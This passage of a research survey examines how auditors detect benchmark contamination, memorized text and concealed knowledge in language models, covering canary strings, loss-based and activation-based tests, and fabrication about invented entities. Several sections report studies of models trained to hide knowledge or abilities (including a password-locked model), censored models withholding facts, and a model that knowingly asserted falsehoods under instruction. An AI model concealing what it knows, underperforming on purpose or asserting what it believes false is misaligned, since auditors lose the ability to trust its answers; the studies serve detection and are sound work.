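for every possible test, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, a test with a false positive rate of 1% cannot have a sensitivity above 2.7%. This covers tests that nobody has invented yet, which no amount of planting can do. But only the developer can provide the guarantee, and it weakens with repetition: for a text that appears 64 times, $\varepsilon$ is 64 times as large, and the limit is meaningless. Canaries can reveal that a claimed guarantee is false, but they cannot confirm it. For example, a median exposure of 5 implies that $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.8, before allowing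 for sampling error.

### Having seen a text and knowing what it says

Even a perfect membership test would not show whether a model knows a fact. Hayes and colleagues took the 713 training texts that their test had most confidently identified as seen, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and measured the probability that it would produce the next 50. The easiest text would have required about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Training on these texts had left a detectable trace, but the model could not recite them. The experiment did not test whether the model had learned any facts from them.

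A membership test may correctly report that a model never saw a biography, even though the model knows everything in it from other pages about the same person. This is less of a problem for an invented person, whose facts appear only where the auditor put them. To find out whether a model knows a fact about a real person, an auditor would have to test every text that mentions the fact or ask the model about it directly.

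Models can also learn from a task without memorizing any text about it. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), Dai, Hu and colleagues studied models trained on test problems through reinforcement learning, with a reward that did not depend on the written reference solution. They found that the models' behaviour could change without a matching rise in probability-based membership signals. A membership test that relies on loss could therefore fail to detect that a model had been trained on the test problems.

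## Canary strings and the detection of benchmark contamination

A model trained on a test's questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Benchmark makers try to prevent this by putting a canary string, a unique identifier, in their files. Developers can then find the files and leave them out of the training data, and outsiders can prompt the finished model for the string to check whether they did. Neither use has worked reliably. Researchers have also built tests that need no planted string, but some common training methods weaken the traces these tests rely on.

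### The BIG-bench string

The use of canary strings began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Its makers wanted the same long hexadecimal string to appear in the task files and in any discussion of them. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that many later benchmarks use a longer string that contains BIG-bench's. Developers who filter for the original string therefore also remove those files, even from benchmarks they have never heard of.

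The string is too long to guess, so a model that produces it without searching the web must have trained on text that contained it. According to the post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced it. So has Llama 3.1 405B, which the tester had to try on a different website because Meta's chatbot looked the string up online. The newest of these models date from November 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same test for a model released in 2026.

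The simple explanation for Gemini 3 Pro is that Google doesn't filter out canary strings, as Dave Orr, an AI product manager at the company, confirmed. Google searches its training data for the contents of benchmarks instead. According to the post, this is weaker because Google can only search for benchmarks it has thought of. The search may also miss a blog post in which a model works through a test problem, or a thread in which ornithologists argue about the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds.

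A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini, apparently Orr, disagreed. The commenter thought searching for the questions was the stronger method, because it catches such pages whether or not anyone added the string, but would have used both. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, also favours both. This seems right, since a content search misses benchmarks that nobody listed and a string filter misses copies without the string.

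A missed copy of a benchmark can make up a larger share of the training data than of the web, because developers use classifiers to select high-quality pages. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English-French models, tested how four such classifiers rank benchmark questions hidden among ordinary web pages. The classifiers whose selections produced better models tended to rank the questions higher. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, a leaked question among them becomes about 20 times as likely to appear in a training batch.

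Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic did filter for canaries. The system card released with the model describes three filters. One removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer matches to a benchmark. Another removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark. The third removed documents containing the BIG-bench string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. If the model learned the string from its training data, either the third filter didn't cover all of that data or it missed some copies, perhaps because of unusual formatting.

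Anthropic found that test questions had got into its training data too. Asked a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Opus 4.5 made a subtraction error, arrived at the fraction 27,903/32,768 and gave the sum of its numerator and denominator as 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem. When Anthropic investigated, it found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data, though the model might have silently corrected its slip, since its count had been right one line earlier. Anthropic now asks benchmark makers to attach canaries to their questions, and people who run the tests to attach them to the models' responses.

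### Reading the result in both directions

A model that recites the canary string has seen it, but may not have seen any test questions. Blog posts about AI evaluations also contain the string, and *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) warns of false positives for this reason. Many files also share the same string, so a model that trained on them saw it far more often than any single question and could easily memorize the string but none of the answers. Reciting the string is therefore good evidence that a developer's filter failed or did not exist, but weaker evidence that a particular score is too high.

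A model's failure to recite the string is even less informative. Anyone who copies a question to another site can leave the string behind, deliberately or not. Many benchmarks are based on older material, such as Wikipedia articles, that never contained a canary string. And if only a few copies with the string entered the training data, the model may have trained on them without memorizing it. The larger Hubble models reproduced planted passages word for word only when the training data contained about 16 or more copies.

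The wording of the request also matters. GPT-4o mini usually recognized "BIG-bench", but when a user asked about "BIG-BENCH", it described a test suite that doesn't exist. A developer could also train a model to refuse such requests, which would hide this sign of contamination without removing any test questions.

### Copies that no string could mark

Training data can contain material that gives away a test but did not come from the test's files. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are texts that pose the same problem in different words. Filters that compare word sequences usually miss these, so the team converted test problems and training texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar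 meanings. A Gemini model then judged samples of the closest matches.

The search covered all of the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data. It still found at least one semantic duplicate for 77.5% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for all 257 tasks in MBPP, a test of beginner-level Python. It also found verbatim copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, even though Olmo 3's developers use ZebraLogic to evaluate the model. It found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries.

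These numbers depend on how many possible matches the team checked. They found duplicates for 28.4% of CodeForces problems when they checked only the closest match for each problem, and for 77.5% when they checked the closest 100. A full search of the pretraining data would probably find more.

Not all of this is leakage, because the tasks in MBPP are so simple that many programmers must have written the same functions without having heard of the test. Neither a canary nor keeping the test secret would have kept those programs out of the training data. Whether they count as contamination depends on what the test is for. Training on them is no problem if the test is meant to measure whether a model can write common Python functions, but it means that MBPP can't show whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

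Spiesberger and colleagues also measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and accuracy on the other half rose just as much. Reworded duplicates worked about as well as exact ones. Results for the other tests were less consistent. Training on exact copies of some ZebraLogic puzzles raised the score on those puzzles from 36.9% to 48.4% and on the rest to 43.4%, while reworded copies hardly helped and in one case made the model worse.

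In a more realistic experiment, duplicates made up 5% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on the mysteries it had seen in reworded form and 54.4% on the others, compared with 50.0% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. A second model, Qwen3, showed a similar gain on the seen mysteries but none on the unseen ones. The 5% may be too high, because the team based it on the frequency of duplicates of MBPP tasks and had found no duplicates of the mysteries.

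This method found reworded questions in data that the developers had already tried to clean. Its main limitation is that it requires access to the training data.

### Traces after reinforcement learning

Most tests that work without the training data look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability. This is harder with reasoning models, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning, a process that makes a model's successful attempts at a problem more likely.

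Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured how much harder contamination is to detect after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on a random half of the questions from six benchmarks, together with worked answers, and kept the other half as a control. This raised its average score to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. They tried ten detection methods before and after a round of reinforcement learning on unrelated problems.

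Reinforcement learning made the contamination harder to detect but left more than half of the model's unfair advantage. Before it, a test based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.755, and a stronger test, which assumes access to data like the developer's, had an AUC of 0.891. Afterwards the AUCs were about 0.61 and 0.80, and longer training brought the loss test close to 0.5, which is chance level. The contaminated model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model that had gone through the same reinforcement learning.

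When the contamination came at the end of training, nearly all of the methods were close to guessing from the start, even though one model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. The methods seem to have missed this because the model also became more confident on the withheld half of each benchmark. They look for a difference between seen and unseen questions, so they fail if training on some of the questions makes all of them familiar to the model. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model trained on the benchmark at all would need to compare the benchmark with something outside it.

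Test questions can also enter during reinforcement learning, and experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest that loss-based tests may miss them there. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, found that earlier tests performed close to guessing in these cases. They designed a new test that relies on how reinforcement learning tends to fix a model on one way of solving a problem.

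Their test asks the model to solve a problem, shows it its own solution and asks for a different one. During both attempts it records the entropy at each token,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ at step $t$. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem plausible. If the two sequences of entropies are very similar, the model has probably stayed on its old path despite the request, and the test flags the problem as seen.

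The test improved the AUC by up to 30% over earlier tests, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and part of the evidence comes from AIME exams with only 30 problems each. A model may repeat itself because a problem has only one natural solution, and Tao and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning makes models rigid on unseen problems too. The test also needs the probability of every possible token, which most commercial services don't provide.

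*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) uses a model's internal activations to detect contamination. The method takes a problem, generates similar ones, and blanks out the key information in all of them. If the model memorized the original problem, its activations should change more for that problem than for the others. The method combines the size of this change with its direction and with how much the activations vary when the problem is reworded.

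Their best result was an AUC of 0.80, with 46% of the seen problems detected at a 5% false positive rate. At those rates, if there were an even chance that the model had seen a problem, a negative result would lower that chance to 36%. These figures are uncertain because each test set had only 30 seen and 30 unseen problems, so a 5% false positive rate allows just one false alarm. All the unseen problems came from AIME 2026, while the seen ones came from older collections, so the method may partly be detecting where a problem came from. The method requires the model's weights and a set of problems known to be clean, which rules it out for most commercial models.

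A cruder method that does work on commercial models is to have a model supply a missing answer option from a multiple-choice question, which should be hard if the model hasn't seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly far more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated ones. Contamination would produce this gap, but so would more predictable options, which the established benchmarks may have. Even some of the new questions seemed to contain patterns that helped the models guess.

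### Having seen the questions and knowing the answers

Even if a test establishes that a model trained on a benchmark, the model may still not know most of the answers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum.

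Even one copy, however, lowered the loss on the test set below the level that uncontaminated training would reach with unlimited computing power, as estimated by extrapolation. An auditor could therefore correctly report contamination in a model that had gained nothing from it.

The heavily contaminated models had also learned very little mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. The models had at most 344 million parameters, which may explain why they failed on reworded problems when the much larger models that Spiesberger and colleagues tested did not.

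Invented facts allow a cleaner measurement. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 tasks, each a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model chooses from four values that all produce working code, but only one gives the right output on hidden test cases. The correct value depends on an arbitrary pairing that Singh made up, so a model can't work it out through skill.

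For each combination of model and task type, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Singh trained each on the pairings for a different half of the tasks, so each served as the unexposed comparison for the other half. Without exposure, accuracy was between 24.7% and 25.0%, almost exactly what guessing would give. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gains were similar when Singh reworded the tasks, and were still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the structure of the database or program.

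These gains are surprisingly small, since each adapter had trained on every pairing 64 times. After correcting for guessing as before, we find that the models knew only about 4% to 14% of the pairings they had been taught. But Singh had scaled the adapters down to between 28% and 44% of full strength for the test, so we can't tell from these results how much a model would normally learn from 64 exposures. The tasks still measure exposure fairly, because unexposed models score at chance.

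### What "no contamination found" supports

Finding no contamination is only weak evidence that the model did not know the answers, because searches are poor at detecting reworded questions and contamination in models trained by reinforcement learning.

OpenAI initially reported strong results for GPT-4 on CodeForces problems and said there was no contamination. But as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues recount, GPT-4 later solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a more recent set. Testing the model on new problems exposed a weakness that OpenAI's own search had missed.

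*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways for an answer to reach a model. The model can train on the test item, on the item's source document, on news of an outcome it is supposed to predict, or on so many similar problems that it can infer the answer from the pattern. It can also find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. Keeping the questions private prevents only the first. A clean training set therefore doesn't show that an agent with internet access answered unaided, and somebody has to check the record of each run.

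Questions about recent or invented facts reduce the need to search for contamination. But a test like LeakScale measures only whether a model has been given the answers, so it can't replace a test of mathematics or programming.

For those tests, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues want developers to report train-test overlap, the extent to which the test data appears in the training data. Only the developer can search the training data of a closed model, and it also chooses which test results to advertise. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each of 30 developers had either published its training data or given an overlap figure for each test set with a clear account of the method. By September 2024, nine had done so. Canaries and other outside tests would remain useful for checking these reports. If a developer reported no overlap but its model could recite the benchmark's canary string, that would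 be reason to doubt the report.

Anthropic's account of Opus 4.5 is unusually frank about its failures and explains its filters in detail, but its decontamination section gives no overlap figure for any benchmark, only the statement that contamination was low for many of them.

Angulo and colleagues propose a standard form to accompany each reported score. The form accepts "unknown" as an entry because nobody can verify by questioning a closed model that a test was absent from its training data. Two coders examined 41 documents, including model reports and evaluation papers, and found none that addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed, mostly about whether a category applied to a document, so the categories probably need clearer definitions before anyone can compare the forms across companies.

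An overlap figure also leaves out any contamination that the developer's search can't detect. A developer that looked only for exact matches could honestly report no overlap with MBPP even if its data contained a reworded version of every task. Developers could measure how much their search misses by planting reworded test questions in a copy of the training data, running the search as usual and publishing the share of planted questions it finds.

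## Telling ignorance from concealment

The last premise of the argument from planting is that the model is not hiding anything. An "I don't know" looks the same whether the model lacks the fact or withholds it. Researchers have therefore tried to read knowledge directly from a model's internal states. To calibrate such a test, they need examples of things the model certainly does not know, and some use invented entities.

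### Why outputs are not enough

A model's expressions of doubt don't necessarily reflect ignorance. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that used phrases of uncertainty more often when it knew the answer than when it didn't, because such phrases are a rhetorical convention in classical texts.

A model can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 600 million parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a yes-or-no logic test, so it did no better than chance. Yet a classifier that read the model's internal states could distinguish questions whose correct answer was "yes" from those whose correct answer was "no", with an AUC of 0.964.

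Deliberate concealment can be even harder to spot. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models hide what they knew about a topic, such as athletes or wars, either through further training or through instructions in the prompt. They had the models write short stories on other subjects, since an auditor may not know which topic a model is hiding. A classifier trained on other models and topics identified the stories of the further-trained models with more than 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For models that had only received instructions, its accuracy was at most 73%, even when it had trained on stories from the same model. For models with more than 70 billion parameters, and for GPT-5, it did no better than guessing.

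The high accuracy on the further-trained models may not mean much. Their stories had become more repetitive and less fluent, so the classifier may have detected damage from the training rather than concealment.

### Why internal tests need certain ignorance

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether the model knows the person named in a question. To train one, researchers need labelled examples of both knowledge and ignorance.

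Calderon and colleagues found that even leading models often fail to recall facts they have stored, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. A probe trained on wrong answers as examples of ignorance would learn to classify stored facts as unknown, which is the mistake it is supposed to correct.

Invented entities avoid this problem if they are absent from the training data. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports that some internal features are active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. When the researchers strengthened a "known" feature while asking about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to fabricate details. The feature therefore seems to influence whether the model answers.

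Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, took more care than most to match the invented names to real ones. For example, they had a language model write Australian-sounding names similar to that of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. They probed the Pythia models, whose only training corpus, the Pile, is public and searchable. In a sample, the typical real name appeared in the Pile between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the typical invented name at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUC above 0.9. It did worst on people and places, the categories with the most invented names that turned up in the Pile. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that these mislabelled names hurt its performance.

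### Activation fragmentation

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a test that needs no trained probe. They start with a question about some subject, together with its answer, and make an anonymized copy by replacing the names. "Harry Potter" becomes "Alex Ryden", and "Hogwarts" becomes "Crystal Academy". They run both texts through the model and average the activations over all tokens at one layer. If $h(q)$ is the result for the original and $h(a)$ the result for the copy, the difference is

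$$\Delta v = h(q) - h(a).$$

The subtraction should cancel whatever the two texts share, such as their grammar, and leave what the names contribute. Peleg and colleagues expect the differences from many questions to point in a similar direction if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't. They call this scattering fragmentation.

To measure the scatter, they divide the questions into ten batches and average the differences in each batch to get one direction. They then compute the mean squared distance between these directions, each scaled to length 1. This equals

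$$D = 2 - 2\bar{c},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine of the angle between two directions. $D$ is 0 if all ten directions are identical and 2 if they are at right angles to one another.

In ten models, Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors. At the layer that best separated the two sets, the Harry Potter differences were more tightly clustered in every model. The table shows four of the models at layer 18 and the share of Harry Potter questions each could answer.

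| Model | Harry Potter questions answered correctly | $D$ for Harry Potter | $D$ for TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 4% | 0.22 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 31% | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 13% | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32% | 1.12 | 1.15 |

### Whether the clusters show knowledge

The two sets of questions differ in much more than whether the model knows the answers. Harry Potter is among the most famous characters in fiction, and the TOFU questions are about the lives of obscure writers. The measured text also includes the answers, so differences in answer length or style could affect the result.

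The name replacements are a bigger problem. The Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world, and the same few names recur. Replacing "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden" should shift the activations in a similar direction each time, whatever the model knows about either name. But 100 questions drawn at random from TOFU cover about 80 authors, each with a different replacement, so we would expect the shifts to scatter even in a model that knew all 80 biographies. Fine-tuning a model on TOFU and repeating the measurement would test this. If the shifts still scattered, the method would be measuring how many subjects the questions cover.

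Peleg and colleagues repeated the comparison with Star Wars and with a second set of Harry Potter questions, and both differed from TOFU in the same way. But both also concern famous fictional worlds with a recurring cast, and TOFU was still the only example of ignorance.

Choosing the layer that maximizes the separation makes the result look stronger than it is. For $D$, the standard effect size (the average gap divided by the spread among models) is 18.9 at the best layer but 3.0 at a fixed layer four fifths of the way through each model. In a separate check on the number of batches, it was 0.74 with ten batches, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the choice of layer probably did not create the separation, because all eight measures still pointed in the expected direction when Peleg and colleagues chose each model's layer using only the other models.

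To confirm that the models did not know the fictional authors in TOFU, Peleg and colleagues report that all ten scored 0% on questions about them. This is the kind of behavioural evidence that their method is meant to replace. By the same standard, the models did not know most of the Harry Potter facts either, since they scored only 4% to 32% on those questions. Gemma-2B had the tightest Harry Potter cluster and the lowest Harry Potter score. The stronger reason to assume ignorance is that the TOFU authors are invented, but TOFU had been public for months before Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models, so those models could have trained on it.

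The study also includes models that had been through unlearning, which is closer to the problem of concealment. After one method, LLaMA-3-8B no longer produced text resembling the right answers about Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. Peleg and colleagues write that the model's clusters hardly changed, which would suggest that the knowledge was still there. But this is true only of Harry Potter, where $D$ went from 0.59 to 0.53. $D$ rose from 0.53 to 0.80 for Star Wars and from 0.42 to 0.75 for Shakespeare. Without independent evidence of what the model still knew, we can't tell which of these results reflects its knowledge.

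### Familiar names and known facts

Even a perfect test of whether a model recognizes a name would not show that it knows a particular fact about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) demonstrates this with four Polish models. It uses 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each of four categories, such as athletes and cities. Probes separated the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly in every model. But when the models described each famous athlete five times, the smallest model made at least one error on all 42, and the largest made no errors on 19.

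*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found a similar gap. The more prominent an entity was, the more likely models were to know its name, but prominence helped much less with dates such as founding years.

Brzezinka tested obscure real athletes as well as famous and invented ones, a control that the comparison of Harry Potter with TOFU lacks. Probes separated famous athletes from obscure ones just as well as from invented ones, so most of the signal comes from fame or familiarity. But they also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.91, although the models should have known almost nothing about either group. Invented names therefore seem to have some distinct property that shows up in the activations. A probe trained with invented names as its only examples of ignorance may partly learn to recognize that property, and then fail to detect a model's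 ignorance of real people.

Brzezinka also corrected for choosing the best layer by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search thousands of times. With random labels, the probe's AUC at the best layer still reached 0.72 to 0.74 or more in one run out of twenty. An AUC of 0.7 at the best of many layers is therefore weak evidence with samples of this size.

Comparing planted entities with matched ones withheld from training would remove most of these differences. An experimenter could fine-tune a model on a random half of TOFU's 200 authors, then measure the scatter for each author using all 20 questions about that author. Both halves would have the same genre, question style and kind of name, so any systematic difference between them would come from the training.

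That difference could still reflect familiarity rather than knowledge of the facts. It would help to add a third group of authors whose names appear in the training text without the facts the questions ask about. If their clusters were as tight as those of the fully planted authors, the method would be detecting familiar names. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow set of documents leaves its own traces in a model's activations, so the experimenter should also mix in plenty of ordinary text.

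Another useful control is to give the same questions to a second model that never saw the planted authors. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that a model's activations reflect both what that model knows and features of the question that any model could pick up. If a probe works equally well on the second model's activations, it is detecting features of the questions.

### Recognizing the right answer

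Police sometimes use the Concealed Information Test to check whether a suspect knows something only the culprit could know. They show the suspect the real murder weapon among several others and look for a stronger physical reaction to it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test to multiple-choice questions.

Dingeto first takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, $x_{\text{right}}$ is the model's activation at the last token of the right option, and $\bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average for the wrong ones. The average difference over all these questions gives a direction,

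$$w = \operatorname{mean}\left(x_{\text{right}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}\right).$$

The method scores each option $j$ in a new question by $x_j \cdot w$ and takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognizes. As few as ten known questions are enough to find a useful direction. Comparing options within the same question largely cancels out differences in fame or genre between questions, so this is a better design than comparing Harry Potter with TOFU.

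Dingeto told eight models to give answers they knew to be wrong. The method still picked out the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions whose answers the models did not know and 25% for guessing. It also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities, including one that answered properly only when given a password, where it found the right option 93% of the time.

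After unlearning, recognition in one model fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. In another model, it fell from 91% to 46% after one unlearning method and to 51% after a second. Dingeto describes the drop to 51% as partial.

The baseline comes from real questions that the model fails, not from invented ones. Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options, so the "unknown" group can include questions that the model got right in three of the four orders. It may also include questions about facts that the model has stored but can't retrieve. Such questions may be why the baseline is above 25%. A drop to the baseline after unlearning therefore shows that the model recognizes the answers no better than it does for questions it fails, but it may still recognize them better than if it knew nothing.

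Withheld biographies would give a cleaner baseline. They have definite answers that the model has never seen, so if the options are equally plausible, it should pick the right one at exactly the chance rate. Singh's tasks with arbitrary pairings came very close to this.

The method is much more useful for a set of questions than for a single one. For a model that Dingeto trained to hide its knowledge, the recognition rate was 85% on concealed answers and 30% on unknown ones. If there is an even chance that this model knows an answer, that chance rises to 74% when the method picks the right option and falls to 18% when it picks a wrong one. An auditor would want much more certainty than that before declaring the model ignorant of a particular fact.

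Dingeto cautions that the results hold only for models not trained to defeat the test. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

### Concealment that nobody built for a test

In the studies by Ashok and colleagues and by Dingeto, the researchers knew a model was concealing something because someone had deliberately made it do so. Such models may be unusually easy to catch, as the repetitive stories suggest. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false claims or refuse to answer, but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

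The team had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions, selected 90 for the test, and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model. Over ten answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of their two main models, gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on honest answers to unrelated questions, it gave 73%. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model had almost certainly learned the additional facts before fine-tuning.

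When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, the model detected false answers nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking directly for a confession was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The team also trained probes on pairs of identical statements about unrelated subjects, with one prompt in each pair telling the model to be accurate and the other telling it to be inaccurate. These probes did nearly as well as the accuracy question on the smaller model, but worse on the larger one.

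This is better evidence about real concealment than a model with a password, but it is weak evidence about ignorance. The list of facts shows what GPT-4.1-mini knew, and the smaller Qwen model may have been hiding the 27% it never revealed or may never have learned them. Casademunt and colleagues also kept the questions that a Qwen model had answered least accurately, and it may have answered some of them poorly because it knew little about the subject.

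Invented events could provide the missing comparison. An auditor could make up a protest in a real Chinese city, check that no such protest took place, and ask a censored model about it alongside real ones. If the model refused both in the same words, the refusal would depend on the subject and would not show what the model knew. The auditor could then test whether a probe responds differently to real and invented protests, using both obscure and famous real ones so that fame alone could not explain a difference.

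## What invented entities show about honesty

Outsiders can rarely read a commercial model's activations, so most honesty tests rely on its replies alone. When the questions are about real things, a wrong reply is hard to interpret. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may be guessing, but it may also have confused two battles or learned the wrong date from a web page. The answer key can be wrong too. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions and answers from Wikipedia pages for *HalluLens*, and found that 2.8% of the answers they checked were incorrect.

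If somebody invented the battle after the model's training ended, and no real battle has that name, none of these explanations works. The model had nothing to recall, so any date it gives is a fabrication.

### Fabrication, error and lying

Suppose a tester writes biographies of 100 invented people, picks each birth year uniformly at random from a 50-year span, and keeps the biographies out of a model's training data. A model that names a year for every person will get about two right, and it can do little to improve that accuracy.

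A model is calibrated if a share $c$ of the answers it gives with stated confidence $c$ are right. Stating 2% confidence each time would be well calibrated here, and stating 90% would be very badly calibrated, although the accuracy is the same. Abstention is a separate choice, since the model could have declined to name a year. Honesty depends on whether the model reports its actual estimate. A model that states 90% is overconfident but honest if its estimate is 90%, and is misreporting if its estimate is 2%.

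A tester who withholds the biographies knows how confident the model should be, but not what the model's own estimate is. Proving that an answer is fabricated therefore does not prove that it is a lie. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, and a model that has never read about a person has no belief about their birth year for its answer to contradict.

A model that describes an invented person might still believe that the person doesn't exist. Some results from PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's set of recombined names, hint at this. Jung and Gonen asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, about 1,060 invented terms. At its low reasoning setting, the model treated 4% of them as real when asked whether they existed, but 55% when asked what they meant. So for at least half of the terms, it doubted or denied the term's existence in one conversation and explained its meaning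 in another.

If a model questions an invented term and later treats it as real, that doesn't prove the model lied. Many of the first replies may have expressed only doubt, and a question that assumes the term exists may change the model's estimate of whether it does. To show a lie, a tester would have to establish what the model believes, then show that it contradicted that belief while still holding it.

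A test called MASK comes closer to this. It establishes what a model believes, then uses the user's message or the developer's instructions to push the model towards saying the opposite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, across 904 such prompts, the model contradicted its stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models did. For example, it wrote that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning shows that it recognized such claims as false but went along with them because the instructions asked for them and it considered them fairly harmless. Making up a meaning for "levamisole dermatitis" is different because the tester has no record of a contrary belief.

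A false statement about something that doesn't exist may not be a fabrication. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and treat factual accuracy separately. By this definition, a chatbot that was trained on the hoax papers about bixonimania and called it a real eye condition was wrong but did not hallucinate.

### How often models fabricate

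Jung and Gonen asked four basic questions about each invented name: whether it exists, what it means, and what date and place go with it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. On a check of 120 replies, its judgements agreed with those of four people about as well as the four agreed with one another.

Six widely used open models answered questions about all 62,411 names. On average, they treated the name as real in 16.2% of replies when asked whether it existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Without Google's Gemma 3 12B, the averages fall to about 10% and 23%, but the second is still more than twice the first.

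Jung and Gonen tested other models on about 1,060 terms and 1,200 names of events, works and places. The table shows how often some of the 23 models fabricated.

| Model | Terms: "Does it exist?" | Terms: "What does it mean?" | Names: "Does it exist?" | Names: "What is it?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
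| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |

The newest of these models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on seven of the eight combinations of question and name type. Specialist training did not reliably help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, fabricated about medical terms roughly half as often as the general model. But a legal version of Mistral 7B fabricated about legal terms in 90% of replies, compared with 64% for the original.

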